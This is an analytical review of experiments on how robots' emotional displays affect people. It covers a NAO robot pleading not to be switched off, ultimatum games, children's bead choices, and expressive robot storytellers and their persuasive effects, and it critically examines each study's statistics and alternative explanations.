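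Horstmann and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether an emotional plea changes what people do. They told 85 participants, nearly all students, that they were helping to test a new algorithm. Each participant spent about ten minutes with a NAO robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter chose the robot's replies from a script. The robot was sociable with about half of the participants, joking and talking about itself, and polite but businesslike with the others.

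The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that the participant could switch the robot off if they liked. NAO immediately begged 43 of the participants not to and said it was scared, but stayed silent with the other 42.

Of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea, in which it said it was afraid, 13 (30 per cent) left it on and the rest tried to switch it off. Of the 42 who did not hear the plea, one (2 per cent) left it on. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but its size is uncertain. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 13 to 42 percentage points.

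Whether the robot had been sociable made no significant difference to this choice. It did affect how long people hesitated before reaching for the button:

| Robot's earlier manner | Response to the announcement | Average hesitation (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | Plea | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Sociable | Silence | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Businesslike | Plea | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Businesslike | Silence | 4.3 | 2.5 |

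The plea had a large effect on how long people hesitated only when it came from the businesslike robot. The researchers had expected people to hesitate longest when the sociable robot pleaded. Among people who heard the businesslike robot plead, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so a few very long waits probably account for much of the gap. These times also leave out everyone who never tried to switch the robot off, so the comparison excludes many of the people the plea affected most.

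### Why people spared the robot

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by its behaviour. One participant wrote that switching it off would have made him feel guilty. He was anticipating guilt, since he had not done anything to the robot. Of the two feelings, only pity has much support in the answers as a whole. The paper doesn't report the reasons of the 30 who heard the plea and tried to switch the robot off anyway, some of whom may have pitied it just as much.

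Surprise explains why people hesitated better than it explains why some left the robot on. People who had spent ten minutes with a businesslike robot had no reason to expect an emotional outburst, and they hesitated longest. But if surprise also made people leave the robot on, those who heard the plea should have spared the businesslike robot more often than the sociable one, and the experiment found no significant evidence of this.

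Liking the robot doesn't explain the hesitation either. Participants liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked the robot more felt more stressed afterwards but did not hesitate longer. Participants with a strong interest in technology took longer to switch off the robot when it pleaded, which Horstmann and colleagues attribute to curiosity about what it would do next.

Some participants may have switched the robot off, or left it on, to please the experimenter. When asked whether the announcement had sounded like a request (1) or a free choice (5), participants answered 2.9 on average, with a wide spread. Those who heard a request had a reason to switch the robot off. Others may have guessed that the experiment was about kindness to robots and left it on for that reason.

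Politeness is harder to rule out. The robot made a direct request to someone standing in front of it, which people can find awkward to refuse even without an emotional plea. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), a robot that had apologised for a mistake asked participants whether it had got the job. One woman answered "maybe", then said "yes" when the system failed to recognise her first answer, although she later named a different robot as her preferred candidate.

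According to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, participants in Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research at Radboud University could either shake a robot or do a boring task. They were willing to shake a silent robot, but chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds. Curiosity alone would have given them little reason to choose the boring task. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot* quotes Wieringa as saying that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that feigns distress.

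People may feel guilty about making a robot whimper without believing that it is in pain. That would reconcile this result with her finding that simulated emotion didn't increase the pain people attributed to a harmed robot. Participants may also just have wanted to avoid an unpleasant sound. An experimenter could test this by having the robot make an equally unpleasant mechanical noise.

### Generosity towards a robot with a changing face

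Economic games measure how much people will give up, which allows finer comparisons than a yes-or-no choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Terada and Takeuchi (2017), in *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face*, had 26 students propose a split of 100 points, worth about ten US dollars, to a robot with a screen for a head.

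The screen showed a simple line drawing of a face. Each student had a minute to set an offer with a slider. For half of them, the corners of the mouth turned up as the offer rose and down as it fell. For the other half, the mouth stayed straight. Students who saw the changing face offered 51.62 points on average, significantly more than the 38.69 offered by those who saw the static face.

The 12.92 per cent gap that Terada and Takeuchi report is in percentage points of the whole sum. Offers were a third higher in the changing-face group than in the static-face group. With 13 students in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. When asked afterwards, ten of the 13 students who saw the changing face said they had realised they were playing against a computer program.

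The students may have felt sorry for the frowning robot, but the experiment did not measure pity or guilt, and two other explanations fit the result:

- A frown may look like a warning that the robot will refuse. A proposer who wants to keep some of the money then has a selfish reason to offer more. In a negotiation experiment that Terada and Takeuchi cite, people conceded more to an angry virtual character than to a happy one.
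- The mouth was straight when the offer was exactly half. Students may have moved the slider until the face looked neutral, or taken the straight line as marking the fair split. Offers in the changing-face group clustered much more tightly (a standard deviation of 7 points, against 17), as one would expect if the face was drawing people to a particular point.

Terada and Takeuchi acknowledge the problem with the neutral face and propose an experiment in which it doesn't coincide with an equal split. A dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, would remove the selfish reason for generosity. They also ran a version of their experiment in which the same drawings represented another person playing through a computer, and the changing face raised offers by a similar amount, 15 per cent.

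An emotional display doesn't always make people more cooperative. Zibetti and her colleagues mention a game about entrusting coins in which participants trusted an emotional robot less than a neutral one and cooperated with it less.

### Children and a disappointed robot

Zibetti and colleagues tested whether children change their choices when a robot looks sad. Twenty-two children aged 6 to 11, from a school in Paris, each made a necklace with QTrobot, a small humanoid with a screen for a face. The child chose a bead and showed it to the robot, which looked happy or sad. The child could then use the bead or swap it for another. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which showed emotion with its face, its body or both. Each child saw every combination of emotion and display twice, for 12 choices in all.

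The children swapped the bead in 124 of 132 trials (94 per cent) after a sad display, but in only 15 of 132 (11 per cent) after a happy one. Using both face and body had no more effect than using one alone, but because the children followed the display about nine times in ten, there was little room for a larger effect.

The children's motives are less clear. The game encouraged them to treat the robot's reaction as feedback, and in the version with both face and body the sad robot also shook its head, which children commonly understand as "no". They could have swapped the bead without feeling sorry for the robot, as they would after a red light or a buzzer. Zibetti and colleagues say they can't distinguish empathy from conformity or a wish to please a likeable partner, and suggest interviewing children afterwards. They also propose comparing the displays with a robot that says "I'm sad" in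 a flat voice. If children swapped as many beads for this robot, the information in the message would be enough to explain their choices.

### Designs that could separate the motives

Each rival explanation predicts a different result when the experimenter changes one feature of the situation:

| Possible motive | What to compare | What the motive predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Participants who hurt the robot and participants who watch someone else do it | More effort to make amends among those who hurt it |
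| Pity | A distressed plea and a calm request for the same thing | More people grant the distressed plea |
| Surprise | A plea and an equally unexpected neutral remark | Both cause the same hesitation |
| Curiosity | The first plea and later repetitions | The effect fades once people know what happens next |
| Politeness | Acting in front of the robot and acting unseen from another room | The effect shrinks in private |
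| Pleasing the experimenter | An experimenter who hints at one choice and an experimenter who hints at the other | Choices follow the hint |

Comparing a distressed plea with a calm request would add the most to the switch-off experiment, where the robot either begged in fear or said nothing. A robot that calmly asked to stay on because it was saving data might have persuaded just as many people. Testing this properly would take a larger experiment. If 30 per cent of people agreed to a fearful plea and 15 per cent to a calm request, researchers would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

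Asking people why they acted can also reveal motives that the experimenters had not considered. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, researchers told participants to hit a robot, stopped them before they did and asked open questions about what they had been thinking. One participant had been looking forward to breaking the robot, and another thought the experiment "needs to be done". Thirteen felt tricked. People may therefore be willing to hit a robot out of excitement or a sense of duty, so their willingness doesn't show that they lack pity.

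### Robots that look guilty

People can tell from a robot's display of guilt that it has done something wrong. Lakatos, Gácsi and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion Attribution to a Non-Humanoid Robot in Different Social Situations*, tested this with MogiRobi, a wheeled robot whose behaviour they modelled on dogs. It has movable ear-like parts and an antenna that it wags like a tail, and a hidden operator controlled it. In the guilt experiment, the robot either had or hadn't broken a rule before it greeted the participant. Participants had to work out from the greeting whether it had broken the rule, and they were able to do so.

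People could recognise that a rule had been broken without attributing guilt to the robot, because any noticeable change in its greeting would be a clue. The participants had also just finished another experiment in which the same robot displayed joy and fear. They may have recognised a fearful greeting and inferred that the robot had a reason to be afraid.

Frederiksen and Stoy (2025), in *Robots can defuse high-intensity conflict situations*, studied remorse in a robot that people were scolding. The robot, Affecta, was a low box on tracks, about 20 centimetres wide. Frederiksen and Stoy told 105 people that it was a delivery robot that had failed for the fifth time to bring their order and had damaged their front door, and invited them to scold it. Affecta estimated each person's anger from their loudness, words and facial expression, and responded more strongly the angrier they seemed.

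In each of five rounds, with about 20 people per round, the robot expressed remorse through only one channel: movement, tilting gestures, coloured lights, sad sounds or animated eyes. Participants then rated how much their scolding had affected the robot. The ratings were very similar across channels, except that those for movement differed significantly from the rest. Frederiksen and Stoy suggest that people who scold a robot feel remorse themselves and therefore care little about how elaborate its response is.

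Their rating of the robot's reaction can't establish this, since someone can see that a scolding has had an effect without regretting it. People may instead have interpreted any reaction that grew with their anger as remorse. The form of the reaction still mattered somewhat, because people in early trials took yellow and red lights for a malfunction, and the researchers switched to green and blue. The robot responded in every round, so the experiment also can't show whether remorse calms people more than no reaction would. The participants also weren't facing a real broken door, and some people in the early trials shouted compliments at the robot to try to trick it.

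People sometimes see remorse or sadness that nobody programmed. One participant in *Believing in BERT* felt bad about turning the robot down for the job and thought it looked sad at the news, but it was not programmed to react at that point. He had seen it look sad earlier, when it apologised for its mistake.

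## Expressive storytelling and listeners' engagement

When a robot tells a story, most of the emotions it displays belong to the characters. The robot isn't reacting to being hurt by the listener or asking for anything. Researchers mainly want to know whether the display increases engagement, meaning how much a person attends to and takes part in an interaction. Someone can be engaged in one way but not another, so it matters what each study measured.

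### The parts of engagement

In *Once Upon a Time*, Barbato, Raggioli and Rossi divide engagement into cognitive, affective and behavioural components, or roughly attention, feeling and participation. Many storytelling studies also test memory, although strictly speaking memory is a result of engagement.

| Part | Common measures | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Direction of gaze, blink rate | People may stare at an unfamiliar machine without following its story |
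| Feeling | Facial expressions, ratings of sympathy for a character | Software may label a frown of concentration as anger |
| Participation | Answering questions, leaning forward | Listening to a story requires little action |
| Memory | Recall tests, retelling, drawings | Scores also depend on skill at speaking or drawing |

Transportation is absorption in a story, a combination of attention, imagery and feeling that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. A listener may be engaged with a robot without being absorbed in its story. For example, a child who watches the robot closely and answers all its questions may be thinking mostly about its fur. A camera that tracks gaze can also miss transportation, because an adult may be completely absorbed in an audiobook while listening with closed eyes.

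Engagement also differs from liking. *Robot, tell me a tale!* (Conti, Cirasa and colleagues, 2020) describes a small experiment from 2006 in which listeners remembered more of a robot's story when the robot looked at them more. Men also liked the robot more when it did this, but women liked it less.

### Expressive robots and human voices

In 2017, Striepe and Lugrin measured transportation, or how absorbed listeners became in a story. Lim and colleagues report that the study assigned 63 Germans aged 18 to 30 to an emotional robot storyteller, a neutral robot storyteller or an audiobook. The emotional robot transported listeners as well as the audiobook did, and the neutral robot transported them least.

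The emotional robot did no better than the human voice in the audiobook, which suggests that its expressions made up for a disadvantage rather than adding something to the story. A robot that shows no reaction to its own story may distract listeners from it, while an audiobook gives them nothing to look at.

The experiment can't show that the emotional robot and the audiobook were equally good. With about 21 people in each group, it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a medium difference ($d = 0.5$). It also had no control robot that displayed the wrong emotions, so livelier behaviour alone may explain the benefit.

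Costa, Brunete and colleagues (2016), in *Emotional Storytelling using Virtual and Robotic Agents*, also found no clear advantage in adding an expressive face to a human voice. Twenty people heard a two-minute parable about a cracked pot that is ashamed of leaking until its owner points out the flowers it has watered. Ten heard only a recording of a woman reading the story. The other ten heard the same recording while an animated character called Greta showed matching facial expressions on a large television. Average engagement ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.6 without the face and 4.9 with it, and empathy ratings were 4.3 and 4.7, but neither difference was significant. The paper suggests that the face helped men more than women, but each group had only five men and five women.

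Lim and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Szabóová, who compared an expressive NAO robot with a neutral one. People rated the expressive robot better overall and were more inclined to think it could understand. These ratings don't show that anyone followed the story more closely. Szabóová also changed features such as the pitch of the robot's voice, and a more varied voice may be easier to listen to, regardless of the emotion it conveys.

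### A physical robot and a virtual one

In a second study, Costa and colleagues compared Greta with Aesop, a realistic full-size humanoid robot. Forty people heard the cracked-pot story from both, in random order. Aesop moved only its head and face. It used the recorded human voice for half of the listeners and a synthetic one for the others.

The researchers measured attention by counting blinks, because people tend to blink less when they don't want to miss what they are watching. Listeners blinked significantly less with Aesop than with Greta, which is reasonable evidence that they watched the robot more closely. But they may have done so because an android across the table is strange, and a single short story can't show whether the effect would last once the robot became familiar.

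The team measured listeners' emotions with software that classifies facial expressions. Listeners showed more sadness and surprise when Aesop used the human voice. Questionnaire ratings, however, did not differ significantly between the two voices. Average engagement was 4.8 with the human voice and 4.5 with the synthetic one, while average liking for the story was 4.6 with the human voice and 4.9 with the synthetic one.

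Costa and colleagues also coded listeners' posture, and found more "neutral" body language with Aesop and the human voice. They counted this as a good sign because they took crossed arms and chin-stroking to indicate a negative attitude. The posture result is weak evidence, since people also stroke their chins when they are interested.

Listeners' facial expressions did not always match the storyteller's. In the first study, when the narrator looked sad about the pot arriving half full, the software detected more anger in the listeners. The researchers suggest that listeners were angry at the injustice to the pot. The listeners may instead have been concentrating, since the story had just begun.

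Both Greta and Aesop displayed emotions throughout, so the second study compares bodies and voices but doesn't test what facial expression adds. The human and synthetic voices also differed in ways other than emotion, such as pronunciation and sound quality. An experiment that isolates the effect of expressiveness would need two voices that differ in little else.

### Flat and expressive voices for children

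In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, Kory Westlund and colleagues (2017) had one actress record both an expressive and a flat voice for Tega, a small furry robot with an animated face. She used a wide range of intonation and emotion for the expressive voice and imitated a speech synthesiser for the flat one. Tega made the same movements in both versions. Forty adults who watched videos of the robot rated the expressive voice as more emotional, but their ratings of its movements did not differ significantly between versions.

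The experiment included 45 children with an average age of five, of whom 23 heard the expressive voice and 22 the flat one. Each session had four steps:

1. The robot introduced itself, and a toucan puppet announced that it was sleepy and dozed off.
2. The robot told a 365-word story about a boy looking for his lost frog, while a tablet showed the pictures. It stopped 11 times to ask a question, such as how the boy felt.
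3. The puppet woke up, upset at having missed the story, and the child retold it with the help of the pictures.
4. The child took a test of six unusual words, such as "crag" and "antlers", and answered questions about the robot.

Each child had heard only three of the six words in the story. On average, children recognised more of these than of the other three, which showed that the story had taught them some words. Four to six weeks later, 34 of the children retold the story to the puppet again. Some comparisons include fewer children because of poor recordings and missed sessions, and those of the later retelling cover 29.

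| Measure | Expressive voice | Flat voice | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words recognised, out of six | 3.8 | 4.2 | not significant |
| Length of first retelling, in words | 192 | 211 | 0.47 |
| Phrases shared with the robot, first retelling | 6.7 | 4.5 | 0.049 |
| Length of later retelling, in words | 169 | 125 | 0.043 |
| Phrases shared with the robot, later retelling | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.039 |

The children's attention, measured by head direction, did not differ between the voices, but their facial expressions did. Software detected more concentration, surprise and overall facial movement in the children who heard the expressive voice (p between 0.03 and 0.05). In both groups, the typical child gave the robot the top score for likeability, so the ratings could not show a difference.

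The expressive voice therefore had no detectable effect on attention, liking or the number of words children recognised. The vocabulary comparison may slightly favour the flat voice, because twelve of the children who heard it were native English speakers, compared with six of those who heard the expressive voice. Native speakers recognised more words than children who were still learning English. Based on each language group's average score, I estimate that this imbalance alone would give the flat voice an advantage of about 0.2 words, roughly half the gap in the table.

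The strongest result was that retellings became shorter over time among children who had heard the flat voice, but stayed about the same length among those who had heard the expressive voice. Among the 29 children with usable recordings of both retellings, the flat-voice group went from 211 words to 125, and the expressive-voice group from 173 to 169. The difference between these changes was highly significant (p < 0.001), but chance may account for some of it, because the flat-voice group happened to start with longer stories and so had more room to shorten them.

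It is less clear that the children remembered more. They had the pictures in front of them, so a longer retelling may show greater willingness to talk. The phrase counts are only partial evidence of memory. The software ignored word endings and minor words, so a child who described a picture of a frog jumping out of a window could match the robot's wording without remembering it. Longer stories also contain more chances for a match. The first retelling is less open to this objection, because the expressive-voice group shared more phrases with the robot even though their stories were slightly shorter.

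Kory Westlund and colleagues think that both groups took in the story equally well, and that children were more inclined to imitate the expressive robot. This explanation fits the results better than a general improvement in memory. They also found that children who answered more of the robot's questions recognised more words, but only with the expressive voice. The difference between the voices in this correlation just missed significance (p = 0.0501), and children who answer more questions may simply have better English.

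Many of the significant results have p-values just below 0.05, and the researchers made dozens of comparisons. They describe the study as exploratory and under-powered. It provides some evidence that an expressive voice affects how children retell a story, but none that it teaches them more words.

### Remembering a tale

Conti and colleagues tested how well 81 kindergarten children in Sicily remembered two Hans Christian Andersen tales told by a NAO robot or a human. Each storyteller used either an expressive or a static style. The children listened in groups and then drew what they remembered, and the researchers counted the story elements in each drawing.

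The expressive robot did about as well as the expressive human and better than the static human. It did better with *The Emperor's New Clothes*, chosen for its factual content, than with *The Ugly Duckling*, chosen for its emotional content. The researchers attribute the difference to NAO's limited ability to express emotion.

The expressive NAO stood up, gestured, varied its voice, added sounds and changed the colour of its eyes, while the static one sat still and spoke in a monotone. Many of the expressive robot's gestures acted out events in the tale. When it clapped its hands over the emperor's clothes, it gave the children a second cue to what was happening, which could help them remember it without affecting their feelings. *The Emperor's New Clothes* may also be easier to draw. Because the children listened in groups, one restless child could have lowered the whole group's scores.

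Robots can also listen to children's stories. In an experiment reported in 2026, 40 children aged 7 to 9 told one story to a NAO robot and another with only a tablet recording them. The children told the robot more complex stories, and observers saw more signs of engagement in their behaviour. Their heart rates rose during storytelling but did not differ between the two sessions. NAO responded with gestures while the tablet did not respond, so the benefit may have come from having any responsive listener, even one that isn't a robot or doesn't display emotion.

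### Whose story the robot tells

The choice of narrator can also affect listeners' feelings. Spitale, Okamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Socially Assistive Robots as Storytellers that Elicit Empathy*, had a QTrobot tell three stories to each of 46 university students. Half heard the stories in the first person, as the robot's own experiences, and half heard them in the third person, as the experiences of another robot called Danny. After each story, students answered eight questions about their empathy for the main character, for a total score from 8 to 40.

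| Main character | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator, or Danny: a companion robot that longs to leave its owner's bedroom | 25.3 | 22.0 |
| Pepper, a robot that loses the use of its arms | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| A child with autism | 26.2 | 25.3 |

First-person narration produced significantly more empathy overall. The gap was largest when the robot told its own story and smallest when the story was about a child, as one would expect if listeners sympathised with the narrator. But these differences in the size of the gap were not statistically significant (p = 0.57) and may be due to chance.

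The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the robot elicited more empathy when the main character was also a robot. The main character had no significant effect across the three stories (p = 0.17), and the child received the highest average score from both groups. The paper's discussion also contradicts the abstract, reporting more empathy for humans.

That conclusion relies partly on a fourth story, which every student heard through headphones, in the same synthetic voice as the robot's, before meeting the robot. It was about a boy with a leg brace who chooses a lame puppy. Students in the third-person group scored it 28.0, significantly higher than any of the robot's stories. So a robot with a face and gestures did not produce more empathy than a voice alone, much as in Striepe and Lugrin's experiment. The comparison is rough, because the headphone story always came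 first and may have been the most moving of the four.

Students' ratings of their own engagement did not differ significantly between first-person and third-person narration, and both groups looked at the robot most of the time. Spitale and colleagues report that students rated the first-person robot as more humanlike, more trustworthy and easier to interact with. Their p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Under the usual two-sided test, only humanlikeness, one of seven ratings, has a p-value below 0.05. First-person narration affected students' feeling for the character but had no clear effect on their attention or engagement.

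### Storytellers that adapt to the listener

When an audience's attention drifts, a human storyteller may speak up, add a gesture or ask a question. Some robots can do the same. Kory Westlund and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Szafir and Mutlu in which listeners remembered more of a story when the robot responded to lapses in their attention with livelier gestures and other cues. They also describe an eight-week study in which a robot and young children took turns telling stories. The children's vocabulary improved more when the robot matched the difficulty of its stories to their ability. The robot adapted its language, so the study offers little evidence about the effects of adapting its emotions.

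Newer systems adapt the emotional display itself. *EmoACT* (Corrao, Nardelli and colleagues, 2025) uses affect control theory, a sociological theory in which emotions arise from the gap between a person's identity and the impression others seem to have of them. The theory describes both on three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or powerless) and activity (lively or quiet).

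Their Pepper robot told a branching story and asked the listener to choose what happened next. It estimated the listener's impression of it from facial expression, gaze, distance and the choices made. If the listener turned down its offer to speak to a stranger, for example, the estimate fell. The software then compared the impression with the robot's fixed identity. For potency ($P$), it also subtracted the gap in activity ($A$):

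$$emotion_P = (impression_P - identity_P) - (impression_A - identity_A)$$

A robot that seems weaker than its identity implies therefore gets a low-potency emotion, such as sadness. The software made similar calculations for the other two dimensions, then chose the closest match among anger, fear, happiness and sadness, or stayed neutral if none was close enough. Pepper expressed the result through its posture and eye colour.

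In the published coordinates for these emotions, anger has a positive evaluation, which puts it very close to happiness (a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction). If this isn't a misprint, the robot may sometimes have looked angry when it should have looked happy.

Each participant met the emotional Pepper and an unemotional one. Fourteen people in Sweden saw a version that displayed emotion only after they made a choice, and sixteen in Italy saw one that did so with each new sentence. The Swedish group judged the emotional robot more capable of thinking and planning than the unemotional one (p = 0.05). The Italian group judged it more capable of both feeling (p = 0.07) and thinking (p = 0.095). The researchers counted anything below 0.1 as significant, so these results are weak evidence. Neither group liked the emotional robot significantly more, and several people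 in Sweden called it frenetic and unnatural.

Corrao and colleagues did not measure whether listeners followed the story more closely. They also compared an emotional robot with an unemotional one, so any benefit could come from the robot showing emotion at all, rather than from its adapting to the listener. An experimenter could isolate the effect of adapting by giving some listeners a robot that replayed the displays from someone else's session. Those listeners would see just as much emotion, but it would be unrelated to their own reactions.

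Barbato and colleagues came closer to such a test in Naples. Their Pepper robot told a fairy tale that the language model GPT-4o made up as it went along, and at each turn it used one of three styles:

- A weak style, with plain narration and neutral gestures.
- A medium style, with a livelier voice, emotional gestures and more direct speech from the characters.
- A strong style, with a question about the story or a choice about what should happen next.

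Thirty-six adults aged 19 to 29 each heard two tales. In one, the robot chose its styles at random. In the other, it used a policy trained on simulated sessions to choose them based on the listener's attention, facial expression and posture.

Adaptation did not increase attention. On a scale from −1 to 1, attention averaged 0.806 with random styles and 0.804 with adaptive ones, so listeners were attentive in about 90 per cent of turns either way, which left little room for improvement. Scores for facial expression were also almost identical. Listeners leaned forward in about 49 per cent of turns with the adaptive robot and 38 per cent with the random one, but individual scores varied widely and the researchers treat the two results as equivalent.

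People rated the adaptive robot as more emotionally aroused. But they preferred the random robot on every measure of social intelligence where the two differed significantly. Barbato and colleagues think this was because the adaptive robot asked fewer questions. It used the strong style in 14 per cent of turns, compared with 22 per cent for the random robot, and 19 of the 36 listeners never experienced that style.

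The way the researchers trained the policy explains why. The software learned to maximise a reward:

$$R = R_C + R_A + R_B + A_{penalty} + P_{penalty}$$

The first three terms reward attention, positive facial expression and leaning forward. The other two subtract penalties for the style and for using it at that stage of the story. Suppose that a question near the beginning regains a listener's attention (0.2), makes them lean forward (0.1) and improves their expression by one step (0.1). These effects add 0.4 to the reward, but the penalties subtract 0.5, so even a successful question lowers the total. The policy therefore avoided questions, the style that involved listeners most directly. A policy with a lower penalty for questions might have done better, particularly with listeners whose attention was less steady to begin with.

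## Whether a robot's expressive storytelling persuades

An expressive robot may draw listeners into its story without persuading them, which would mean changing their attitudes, beliefs or behaviour.

### How stories are supposed to persuade

The theory of narrative persuasion begins with transportation, or absorption in a story. Green and Appel (2024) describe people as entering a story's world and coming out changed, at least for a while. One suggested reason is that absorption lowers resistance, because someone busy picturing a scene has little attention left for arguing with it.

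Stories differ in how well they absorb people, and one proposed cause is the emotional shift, a turn from good events to bad or from bad to good. Nabi and Green developed this idea in *The Role of a Narrative's Emotional Flow in Promoting Persuasive Outcomes*, published in 2015. Put together with later work, the theory has four steps:

1. People choose a story partly because they want their mood to change.
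2. The ups and downs draw them in and keep them absorbed. *Emotional shifts event congruent emotions and transportation in narrative persuasion* (2023) compares this to a roller-coaster ride, during which the audience takes in the message without meaning to.
3. Absorption makes the message more effective.
4. Afterwards, people look for more information or talk about the story, which prolongs its influence. *The Experience of Emotional Shifts in Narrative Persuasion* (2022) includes this among the theory's predictions.

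The theory is plausible but not well established. In a doctoral thesis on emotional shifts, Winkler calls the evidence scarce and inconclusive, partly because researchers have lacked ways to measure the shifts as people experience them.

The shifts are in the text, but a narrator can make them easier or harder to feel. One relevant factor is affect congruency, the match between the emotion a robot displays and the emotional content of what it says. Appel and colleagues cite an experiment by Decety and Chaminade in which actors told sad or neutral stories with a happy, neutral or sad expression. Viewers found the storytellers less sympathetic when their expression didn't match the story, but Decety and Chaminade did not measure absorption or persuasion. In another study Appel and colleagues cite, a robot's mismatched expressions had no detectable effect on how well listeners understood its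 story. If a mismatch does weaken a story's influence, it may do so by changing how people feel about the story rather than how well they understand it.

### A robot advertises an energy bar

Appel and colleagues tested the theory with Reeti, the cartoon-like robot head. Reeti told 91 students, one at a time, a 155-second story about itself. In the story, Reeti is happily working for its owner when it starts to lose energy and notices the owner looking for a new robot. Then it discovers an energy bar called Lifebar, recovers its strength and wins back the owner's affection. The brand is real, but no local shop sold it. Eleven students already knew it, and leaving them out made little difference to the results.

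Two coders had labelled the emotion in each passage. In the matching version, Reeti's face followed these labels, with 12 joyful expressions and 10 sad ones. In the contradicting version, the researchers swapped joy and sadness. In the third version, Reeti only blinked.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Matching face | Contradicting face | Blinking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.84 | 4.20 | 3.68 |
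| Fit between voice and story | 4.42 | 3.39 | 3.25 |
| Likeability of the robot | 6.09 | 5.57 | 5.51 |
| Attitude to the brand | 5.65 | 5.45 | 5.59 |
| Intention to buy | 3.39 | 2.85 | 3.23 |

The versions differed significantly on the first three measures but not on the two about the product. The matching face had a large effect on transportation compared with the other two versions together ($d = 0.80$). The contradicting face scored higher on average than the blinking face, which showed no emotion, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.086).

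This is good evidence that a narrator's face can strengthen the second step of the theory. It doesn't test whether emotional shifts cause transportation, because every student heard the same text. Testing that would require some listeners to hear a version of the story without those shifts.

The experiment offers much less support for the third step, from absorption to persuasion. Students in all three groups rated the brand at about 5.6 out of 7. Appel and colleagues suggest that the story itself may have made the brand look good, regardless of the robot's facial expressions. But no group rated the brand without hearing the story, so we can't tell whether the story raised the ratings. The researchers also note that the participants studied media communication, and their knowledge of marketing may have affected their answers.

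The sample could also have been too small. The matching-face group scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on intention to buy than the other two groups combined. With 91 people, the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The paper's correlations also give little support to the idea that absorption persuades. If it did, the most absorbed students should have thought best of the product, but absorption (measured as "transportation") correlated only weakly with attitude to the brand (0.19) and intention to buy (0.15), and neither correlation was significant. Liking for the robot had slightly stronger correlations with both (0.28 and 0.29), and these were significant. The difference is too small to show that liking matters more than absorption, and the correlations may arise partly because some people rate everything highly. Still,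 a matching face could help to sell a product by making the robot more appealing, even if the listener is not absorbed in the story.

### A voice that seemed to change

Reeti's synthetic voice was identical in all three versions, but students who saw the matching face agreed more strongly that the robot's tone of voice reflected the course of the story ($d = 0.82$). Appel and colleagues call this the illusory intonation effect.

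They compare it to the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips form one sound changes the sound a person hears. The comparison is loose because Reeti only opens and closes its mouth, without forming individual sounds. They also consider a halo effect, in which one attractive quality leads people to assume others. On that account, students saw a face that suited the story and assumed the voice did too.

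A simpler explanation is the wording of the questionnaire, which used almost the same words to ask whether the robot's face reflected the story and whether its voice did. Students who agreed with one statement may have agreed with the other to be consistent, without hearing anything different. Their answers to the two did correlate fairly strongly (0.50).

An experimenter could separate these explanations by playing listeners several recordings afterwards, from flat to lively, and asking which one the robot had used. If listeners who had seen a matching face picked a livelier recording, the face would have changed what they heard or remembered hearing. Either way, in experiments where people rate the voice of a robot whose face is moving, the ratings may partly reflect the face.

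### Counting the energy bars

While the students filled in the questionnaire on the far side of the room, the experimenter put a bowl of twenty Lifebars by the door, then offered each student as many as they liked on the way out. Of the students who had seen the matching face, 96.7 per cent took at least one, compared with 77.4 per cent of those who saw the contradicting face and 76.7 per cent of those who saw only blinking. The difference was significant (p = 0.046).

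The percentages correspond to 29 of 30 students, 24 of 31 and 23 of 30. Fifteen people refused a bar altogether, one in the first group and seven in each of the others. To calculate the p-value, suppose that the robot's face made no difference, so that those 15 refusals could have fallen on any of the 91 students. The probability of exactly this split is

$$\frac{\binom{30}{1}\binom{31}{7}\binom{30}{7}}{\binom{91}{15}} \approx 0.003$$

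where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ people from $n$. Adding the probabilities of all the other splits that are at least as unlikely gives 0.046, the published figure.

Repeating the calculation with one student's choice changed shows how much depends on a single snack:

| Scenario | Matching | Contradicting | Blinking only | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 29 of 30 | 24 of 31 | 23 of 30 | 0.046 |
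| One more refusal after the matching face | 28 of 30 | 24 of 31 | 23 of 30 | 0.18 |
| One fewer refusal after blinking only | 29 of 30 | 24 of 31 | 24 of 30 | 0.08 |

This test looks for any difference among the three groups, whereas Appel and colleagues had predicted that the matching face would do better than the other two. Comparing the matching-face group with the other two combined tests that prediction more fairly and gives a stronger result, with a p-value of about 0.02. But if one more person in the matching-face group had refused, the p-value would have been about 0.08.

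The bars were also one of three measures of persuasion, and the other two showed no significant effect. The finding is therefore suggestive and needs repeating with many more people. A difference of 20 percentage points would matter to an advertiser if it held up, but the experiment was too small to show whether the true figure is closer to 5 or 35.

Even a reliable difference might not mean that the story persuaded students. A student who had enjoyed meeting the robot might take any free snack because they were in a good mood, or to be polite to the experimenter. Offering a second brand alongside Lifebar would help to test this. Mood would be the likelier cause if the matching face increased the number of people taking either bar, and the story's message would be likelier if it increased only the number taking Lifebars.

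The result fits the theory in one respect. Appel and colleagues note that people are often unaware of how marketing influences them, so their behaviour could change even if their stated opinion doesn't. But the paper doesn't report whether the most absorbed students were the ones who took bars, as the theory predicts.

### Gaze and gesture in a fable about lying

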